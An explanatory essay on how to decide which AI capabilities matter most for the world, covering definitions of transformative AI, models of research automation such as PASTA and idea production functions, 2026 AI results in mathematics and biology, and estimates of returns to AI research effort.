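# How to Judge Which AI Capabilities Matter Most for the World

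## What a criterion for important AI capabilities has to do

A criterion for important artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is a rule for deciding which of the things AI systems can do matter most for the world. Current systems write software, translate documents, propose experiments, hold conversations and find security flaws, and each new model adds to the range. Nobody can follow all of these abilities with equal care, so a government that wants early warning of upheaval, a foundation with a fixed budget and a laboratory choosing which tests to run before a release must each pick a few to watch. Their choices depend on a view, often unstated, of how an ability comes to have a large effect on the world.

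Arguments over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly human breadth of ability, show how much the choice of criterion matters. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that present systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions that measure task performance supported the claim. Definitions that rank systems on a ladder of levels, borrow from human psychometric tests, or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer systems. But the definitions disagree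 because they measure different quantities, not because of when the evidence was gathered.

### Capability, deployment and effect

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. Deployment is the use of the system in products, workplaces and institutions. An effect is what happens in the world as a result. People often confuse these, as when they treat a high test score as evidence of an effect on the labour market.

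*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and effect as stages that follow one another in time. A system first has a capability, probably while it is still inside the company that built it. Later it enters widely used products, and later still it begins to affect productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the number of users measures deployment, and quick uptake does not by itself shorten the wait between use and effect.

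Forecasts that seem to clash may therefore be compatible. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 could both be right. They partly explain the results of a well-known survey of AI researchers this way. The median respondent in 2023 expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. That explanation is doubtful, because *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes an earlier survey with much the same pair of questions, in wording meant to be logically equivalent, and the median answers still differed widely, at 45 and 120 years away. Some of the gap probably reflects how differently people think about "tasks" and "jobs" rather than a considered view about the pace of deployment.

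Which of the three to watch depends on the decision. Policymakers can wait for some signs of an effect before setting education and labour policy. Safety measures usually have to come earlier, because a dangerous capability may matter before many people have access to it, sometimes when only one user or the developer does.

Nor can we predict a capability's social effects from the capability alone. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that expects AI to spread and change society much as earlier technologies did. Its companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that the social effects of powerful technologies emerge from the interaction of technology and people, and can seldom be predicted from the logic of the technology alone. AI companions and the mental harms that some users suffer from flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise, while the widely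 forecast use of AI to manipulate elections, by the guide's account, has not materialised. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they are a reason to be wary of inferring how AI will affect society directly from what it can do.

### The parts of a criterion

Suppose an AI system can interpret camera footage and private messages as well as a trained analyst. A usable criterion has to supply the several further claims needed to judge whether that capability is important.

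A claim that an AI capability matters needs a channel, meaning the chain of steps by which the capability produces its effect. Writing the steps down lets people dispute each one separately. For surveillance, the chain might be that interpreting large amounts of data takes less labour, so a state can watch its whole population instead of a few suspects, which makes organised dissent harder. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, mentions such a leap in surveillance as a possible source of very large change, but adds that its importance would depend on how it played out. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, think the outcome depends more on politics than on technology.

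It also shows which step is the bottleneck, the one that still limits the result after the others have become fast or cheap. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies this idea to harm. It counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when the skill materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to a harmful outcome. For example, a model can produce propaganda in bulk without supplying an audience that trusts it.

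A criterion must also specify which effect it concerns and the level at which that effect counts as large. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal) lists nine areas of concern, including economic growth, income distribution, decision-making power, safety risks and human well-being. The choice of effect matters because mass surveillance, for example, could change who holds power while barely affecting growth. The criterion must then specify how capable a system has to be to produce an effect of that size. The effect of surveillance might grow steadily as the system handles more of the footage, or most of it might come only when the state no longer needs human analysts, who might refuse to cooperate.

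A criterion also has to compare what happens with AI to what would happen without it, since a secret police force may already have informers and wiretaps, and an economy may already be growing. For misuse, CSIS recommends asking what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. Researchers use the term uplift for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. The choice of baseline matters because if evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, every step may look small while the total uplift since the first model is very large.

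The last part is reversibility. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Electricity meets this test because a society that gave it up would probably suffer catastrophic loss of life, and nuclear weapons meet it because they permanently changed the calculations of great powers. The QWERTY keyboard, in use since the 1870s and widely considered a poor layout, nearly meets it too. Permanence alone therefore doesn't make an effect important, but it adds weight to an effect that is already large, because mistakes are hard to correct.

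### Criteria defined by effects

One way to build a criterion is to start with the size of the change that AI would ultimately cause in the world. The best-known example is transformative AI, which Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Karnofsky arrived at this criterion by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether AI could compare with them. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large settled civilisations. The industrial revolution brought mechanised production and the beginning of self-sustaining economic growth. He observed that two such transitions had occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concluded that nobody should dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. Such transitions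 are also rare, so this history supports the possibility of a third but is little help in estimating its probability.

Readers tend to underestimate how much the first industrial revolution, the benchmark here, changed the world. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

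Many important technologies do not meet that standard. Economic historians use the term general-purpose technology for one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many applications and many spillovers into other activities. Standard examples are steam engines, electricity and computers. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but are not a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use this contrast to distinguish how many aspects of life a change affects (its breadth) from how great the change is (its extremity). They propose three levels, each requiring practically irreversible change.

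| Level | Change | Historical analogue | AI that might lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education | The impact of nuclear weapons on warfare | Widespread use of existing surveillance tools or of autonomous weapons |
| Transformative AI | Across most important aspects of life, typically with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, or automated decision-making learned from large stores of data |
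| Radically transformative AI | Equally broad, and extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks, or that automate substantive parts of science |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical level here, so the same term is used for changes of two very different sizes. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, uses Karnofsky's larger sense in its reference entry *Transformative AI*. The radical level is also the only one of the three whose analogues are whole periods. Historians do not agree that any single invention, even the steam engine, caused the industrial revolution on its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may be less like a single invention than like a method that produces a cluster of inventions.

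Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee instead set the threshold by share of work. For their survey, they defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50% or more of economically useful work, though they acknowledged that researchers had no agreed threshold. A percentage looks easier to check than a comparison with the eighteenth century. Their questionnaire, which 164 people at three AI conferences completed in 2018, asked when AI systems could feasibly do a given share of all the distinct tasks that people are paid to do, at the level of a typical human. This differs from the definition in two ways. AI systems that could do a task replace people only if they are deployed. Also, half of all distinct tasks need not make up half of all work, since some tasks fill millions of working days and others hardly any.

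In 2018, the median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of tasks and saw a 50% chance that it could do half of all tasks by 2028. If those answers were correct and firms were slow to adopt the technology, AI would reach the feasibility threshold while most people still had their jobs.

The main weakness of criteria defined by effects is that they specify how big the change must be but not which ability to watch for. Karnofsky recognized this problem and gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of several ways. It could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs worldwide or account for more than half of world wages. Or it could be central to surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology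 that drives the transition directly. An evaluator would need quite different tests for scientific research, office work and state surveillance. Even the two measures of work can give different results, because a well-paid minority of jobs may account for half of all wages.

Timing is another problem. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, warns that people may be able to call a system transformative only in retrospect, after it has spread through the economy. A judgment made that late is nearly useless to a regulator who has to act before release. The delay would matter less if smaller transformations reliably came before larger ones and gave warning of them, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether they do.

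### Criteria defined by abilities

The alternative is to start with something that people can test in a system before it is deployed. Some of these criteria are broad. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for example, uses human cognitive abilities as its reference point. Others cover only a few skills. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping AGI as a basis for policy and watching for sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, arguing that a system could threaten national security even if it could not fold clothes or drive a car.

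A test of ability cannot establish why its result matters. The Institute for Law & AI notes that general human-like ability may be the wrong target for anyone concerned with society, since serious harm could come from systems that are neither general nor human-like. A list of particular skills may be too narrow and omit the one that turns out to matter. Any measurable proxy can also become a worse guide over time to what it was meant to track. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls grew steadily less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries.

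A criterion that can guide decisions therefore has to join the two ends. It names an ability that people can test for and makes a claim about the channel from that ability to a large effect. Six such criteria recur in the debate, and their central claims are these:

- AI that automates science and technology would matter most, because new technology drives the largest changes in how people live; Karnofsky's term for AI that does all the human work involved is PASTA.
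- AI that automates AI research would matter most, because each improvement could speed up the next and bring every other capability forward.
- The decisive ability is doing a large share of paid work across the whole economy, most of which lies outside research.
- General intelligence beyond the human level is what counts, since smarter-than-human AI could outperform people in almost any domain, including unfamiliar ones.
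- Capabilities matter in proportion to the power over others that they give to a state, a company, a small group or an AI system itself.
- The capabilities to watch are those that could cause or enable a catastrophe, and developers should define some of them in advance as tripwires for stronger safeguards.

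## Automating science and technology

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, briefly argued for this criterion in a 2017 talk at Google. He argued that science and technology have changed the welfare of humans and animals more than anything else, for better and for worse, so automating innovation could change the world on a scale not seen since the Industrial Revolution. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems with this potential, and he thought that people then alive would probably see something like an automated scientist.

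The argument combines its claim about history with a second claim, that AI systems able to do research would greatly speed up innovation. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, innovation could matter enormously even if AI sped it up only a little.

### Technology as a driver of change

The economic record since 1700 mostly supports the historical claim. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts growth after the Industrial Revolution at roughly 10 to 20 times the earlier rate. He uses a figure of 1.8% a year for productivity growth since then. At that rate, the same labour and capital can produce about fourteen times as much after 150 years. Anyone in 1870 would have found it hard to imagine the technologies behind that rise.

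Earlier history fits less well. Better farming mostly made populations larger rather than richer, and the skeletons of early farmers often suggest worse health than those of the foragers before them. Mechanics and craftsmen built most of the early industrial machines by trial and error rather than from formal science. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists began to work out the theory of heat engines. An AI system that could only read papers and prove theorems could not have done much of the work that produced the Industrial Revolution.

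Politics has also driven major changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists developments from the century after 1925, including decolonisation, feminism, fascism and state communism as well as penicillin, transistors and the atomic bomb. History therefore supports a somewhat weaker claim than Soares's. The largest changes in material life needed new technology, but institutions and political choices did much to determine who gained from it.

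### Researchers as the scarce input

In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* described PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA could be a single AI system or a collection of systems that together do all the human work involved in advancing science and technology. Computers already help with research, but new ideas still depend on human minds, whose number grows slowly. Companies could copy AI researchers, run extra copies for a single project and run them at different speeds. Some of the copies' ideas would be about how to make better or cheaper copies, so more ideas would allow more AI researchers, who would then have more ideas.

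Karnofsky wanted to get away from the debate over AGI and thought something narrower would be enough. One system might write papers, another design manufacturing processes, and a third judge whether a result was original, and "manager" systems might divide up the work. None of them would need the full range of human abilities. He expected such systems to come from many separate products, each with its own revenue, rather than from one deliberate project.

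But "all the human work" in research includes choosing questions, repairing equipment, recruiting patients for trials and persuading suppliers to make an unusual part. A collection of systems that did all of this would be fairly general as a whole, even if each system were narrow.

### When ideas produce more ideas

Economists describe this mechanism with an idea production function, a formula that relates research inputs to new knowledge. A common version is:

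new ideas per year = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here S is research effort, A is the stock of knowledge and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling effort doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but adds only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is above 0, past discoveries make new ones easier, as when a better microscope opens up a field. If it is below 0, each new discovery takes more work because researchers have already found the easy ones. Between 0 and 1, knowledge helps, but not enough for a constant number of researchers to keep A growing at a constant percentage rate. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 both for the whole economy and for Moore's law, the regular doubling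 of the number of transistors on a chip.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, θ · S^λ · A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises unless S rises too. Human science has kept up its pace partly by adding researchers. If their effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at λn/(1 − φ). For example, with λ = 0.5, φ = 0 and effort growing by 4% a year, it settles at 2% a year.

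AI could change this by making research effort depend on the level of knowledge. Suppose each advance makes it possible to run proportionately more AI researchers, so that S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). It rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1, stays constant if the sum is exactly 1, and falls if it is less than 1.

If λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, their sum is 1.25 and the growth rate of knowledge rises with the fourth root of A. If knowledge initially grows at 2% a year, the rate reaches 4% by the time A is 16 times as large. The first sixteenfold increase takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that takes 25. The intervals keep halving and add up to 200 years, at which point the formula gives infinite knowledge. Energy, materials or the time needed for experiments would limit growth before then.

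If λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.25, which sum to 0.75, and growth again starts at 2%, the first sixteenfold increase takes 200 years, by which time growth has halved to 1%. The next takes 400 years and the one after that takes 800, so progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

Copyable researchers are therefore not enough for an explosion. If φ is zero or negative and λ is at most 1, φ + λ cannot exceed 1. Growth could then accelerate only if research effort grew faster than knowledge, for example because companies spent the proceeds of each advance on more chips.

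### What one slow step does to the whole

The formula treats research effort as a single quantity, but research consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up only some of them. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, making a share p of the work s times faster makes the whole 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose that nine tenths of a project's time goes to work that AI can speed up, and the last tenth goes to a clinical trial that nobody can hurry. Making that work 10 times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster, and making it 100 times faster makes the project 9.2 times faster. Even if the work took no time, the project would be only 10 times faster, because the trial would still take a tenth of the original time.

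One objection to PASTA is that its definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up would be. AI systems could take over every human activity in research and speed it up only slightly or enormously. The change might also be gradual. Computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that once filled scientists' days, and a scientist from 1900 might say that machines had taken over most of the work. Yet growth has stayed at familiar rates, and going from 90% to 99% automation might not noticeably change it either.

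The best reply draws on Karnofsky's explanation of why today's computers have not set off the loop. They cannot do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently, so people still limit progress. By Amdahl's law, automating 90% of the work can make the whole at most 10 times faster, and automating 99% can make it at most 100 times faster. This ceiling disappears only when no human work remains, so long experience of partial automation is a poor guide to complete automation. The argument explains why the speed-up could be very large, but not how large it would be. If the last tenth of the tasks takes decades to automate, the ceiling will also rise slowly.

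In Jones's model, a laboratory spreads a fixed budget over many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit total output. This last factor depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. In Jones's main examples, the elasticity is one half, the value implied by Amdahl's law, and machines initially account for a third of research spending.

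| What AI achieves | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Unlimited productivity at all the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of the tasks that people now do | 4 times |
| The same, plus nine tenths of the tasks that people now do | 225 times |

The last figure exceeds the tenfold gain that Amdahl's law allows when a tenth of the work remains, because Jones lets the laboratory move its money. People account for two thirds of spending at the start, so a tenth of their tasks accounts for a fifteenth of spending. Making everything else instant and free speeds up the work 15 times. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and do them 15 times as intensively, for a total gain of 15 times 15, or 225. But this second gain requires that money can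 speed up the remaining tasks. More staff can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients to four months.

Jones also asks what it would take to make progress ten times faster, his threshold for transformative AI. At the same elasticity, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however good it was at them. If it took over 60% of those tasks, it would also have to make machines about 100 times as productive. If it took over 80%, a tenfold improvement would be enough. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI model working at many times human speed. In Jones's example, they would not make progress ten times faster if more than half of human research tasks could not be done on a computer.

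These results depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones uses one half because his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found about that value in the median field. That study compared people's contributions to research, not machines', so it bears only indirectly on AI. He also notes that computers can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, greatly sped up one important step in drug design without speeding up drug design as a whole very much.

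A criterion that counts only tenfold accelerations would exclude much smaller gains that still matter. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people in 150 years would have about 50 times today's standard of living.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a far larger acceleration is more likely than not, partly because the supply of AI thinking is growing so fast. By their estimate in March 2025, the computing power needed to run a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run systems was growing about 2.5 times a year. Companies could therefore run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

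AI research effort adds a negligible amount to the total while it is far smaller than human research effort, however fast it grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI effort to equal human effort within two decades and perhaps within one. After that, they argue, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI research effort. Their cautious scenario assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing, that other trends have slowed and that AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. In that scenario, AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over a decade.

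They then use an idea production function to estimate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. The increase is more than tenfold because returns diminish in both of the ways described above. As a rough check, human research effort growing at 4% a year increases about fiftyfold over an ordinary century, just to keep progress steady. A compressed century needs that same increase, multiplied by at least ten to produce ten years' results in each year, or about 500-fold in total. The cautious scenario far exceeds this, and on their simple model it would yield more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

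The argument does not require λ + φ to exceed 1. Research effort rises because companies build more computers and use them more efficiently, so there could be a decade of very fast progress even if the loop from ideas to more ideas would fade without that growth in computing.

Physical experiments are the main difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and do the equivalent of millions of years of thinking to design the best experiments. To allow for the remaining delays, they round the required increase in effort up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. That allowance assumes enough thinking can make up for scarce laboratories. If thinking and experiments replace each other as poorly as in Jones's examples, and most of the work still needs people or equipment, that work will cap progress no matter how much thinking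 AI does. So the disagreement is largely about how far reasoning can replace physical work, and faster AI growth doesn't settle it.

They also disagree about how to add up progress across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the average matters, not the slowest field. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth of development. Jones argues that bottlenecks appear again when discoveries reach the economy, because the slow areas limit the total most. His example is health, where the failure of any one organ can end a life. Which view is right depends on the effect in question. Longer lives or higher incomes may have to wait for the slow fields, but one fast field could be enough to produce a new weapon.

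MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speed matters in itself, because human judgment would not speed up with the technology. If twentieth-century events had happened ten times faster, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

AI researchers were divided on whether AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent chose the middle option, a 41–60% chance that the argument for this was broadly correct, and the median had not changed since 2016. AI researchers are not necessarily experts on laboratories or economic growth, so the survey is better evidence of how uncertain they were than of whether the argument is correct.

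### What AI does in mathematics

Jones's model suggests considering both the share of a field's work that AI can do and how well it does any one part. Mathematics should be the most favourable field for automation, since nearly all the work is reasoning and proofs don't require a laboratory.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful as a literature search but was not new mathematics.

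By August 2026 the claims had much better support. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an internal version of the company's Astra model had found the solutions for about $2,000 of computation in total. People then worked with the model to write the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that this check removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other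 problems the model had failed to solve.

The count of failures matters because ten successes in 20 attempts would mean something quite different from ten in 2,000. In September, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a test that fixes the set of problems in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open. Each AI system gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Of the five systems in the first evaluation, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two of the 68 (3%).

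By October 29, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is evidence of rapid progress on problems that were open in August, but it doesn't show how many AI solved. The first evaluation is a better measure of what AI systems could do alone on a limited budget, though newer models or larger budgets may produce much better results.

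OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was far bigger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of them the work of an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 therefore doesn't give a success rate. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, but mathematicians had not confirmed the major results when the manuscripts appeared.

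Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results came with a machine-checkable Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

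If Sutherland is right, AI can now do much of what used to be the hardest step in mathematics, finding a proof. Other steps, such as checking proofs that lack formal versions, then take up more of the remaining time. Infobae quotes a mathematician who called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hundreds of papers arriving at once have made expert attention a bottleneck, even in a field without laboratories. This bottleneck may not last, since AI systems could write more Lean proofs and clearer explanations, and later systems may be able to build on results that few people have read.

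It is less clear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of them itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to choose problems as well as solve them, which would bring mathematics closer to PASTA than any single proof does.

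### What AI does in natural science

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) spent 21 hours searching gene databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

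Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The team had not published its findings but had shared key parts with Claude while using it for code and drafts. Mestre asked whether that material had helped train later models. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work. It also said the company acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself.

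If Claude found the pattern independently, it took less than a day to produce analysis that matched specialists' earlier, unpublished work. If Mestre's material somehow reached the model, the episode is much weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without more information about the model's training.

The agents did only the early part of the research. Anthropic's scientists gave the initial direction and ran the laboratory experiments. Nobody has yet established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and the work has not passed peer review. If the search would have taken three months of a four-year project to find out how such a system works, cutting it to a day would shorten the project by about 6%. The gain would be larger if faster searches turned up enough good leads that biologists wasted less time on poor ones, but they would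 still have to test the leads in the laboratory.

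## Automating AI research

AI systems may take over AI research sooner than most other kinds of work because AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. The biologists who followed up Claude's search of gene databases, by contrast, were still limited by the speed of laboratory work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that many results in AI research have a clear score, that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work, and that automating research would give a company a large advantage over its rivals.

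Automating AI research would replace few workers, because the field is small, but it could make every other AI capability arrive sooner. The argument is that better AI systems would do better AI research, which would produce still better systems. Chan and colleagues think this could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

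Early arrival is most dangerous where defences need more physical work than threats do. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to make, deliver and administer every dose of a vaccine. If both designs came ten years early, the vaccine factories would still take just as long to build. On computer networks, defence might keep up with attack more easily, since software can do much of the work of both.

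In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that an explosion must follow. Even complete automation would not cause an explosion if each improvement were much harder to find than the one before, or if the machines ran short of something else they needed.

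### The loop on a fixed stock of computers

Most of the dispute concerns a software-driven explosion, in which progress accelerates without additional chips or human researchers. Adding chips requires factories and data centres that take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once.

A company with an AI system that can do everything its researchers do could run many copies of it on the computers the company already owns. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, ten trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times larger or smaller, and the estimate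 assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, far fewer than even the low estimate of two million.

The copies then look for better software, such as ways to train or run a model with less computation. If they halve the computation needed to run a model of a given ability, the same computers can run twice as many copies. More efficient training lets the company build a more capable model with the same computers, though nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is worth. Either improvement gives the company a stronger workforce to work on the next one.

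That improvement will probably be harder to find, because researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The loop therefore speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

### Returns to research effort

Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation of the idea production function, r = λ/(1 − φ), so r is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1.

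Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new work as the last. Going from 1 unit to 2 takes one unit of work, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. Suppose that AI does all the research, that its copies don't duplicate one another's work, and that the latest doubling took a year.

If r is 2, the doubling made software four times as efficient. Four times as many copies then have twice as much work to do, so the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If r is 1, twice as many copies have twice as much work to do, so every doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, only 1.4 times as many copies have twice as much work to do, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 years and the one after that takes two. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

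Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has doubled slightly more often than staff, which gives an r of 1.07.

He compares this with estimates from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The ranges are not all the same kind of statistical interval.

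| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models, mainly when running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

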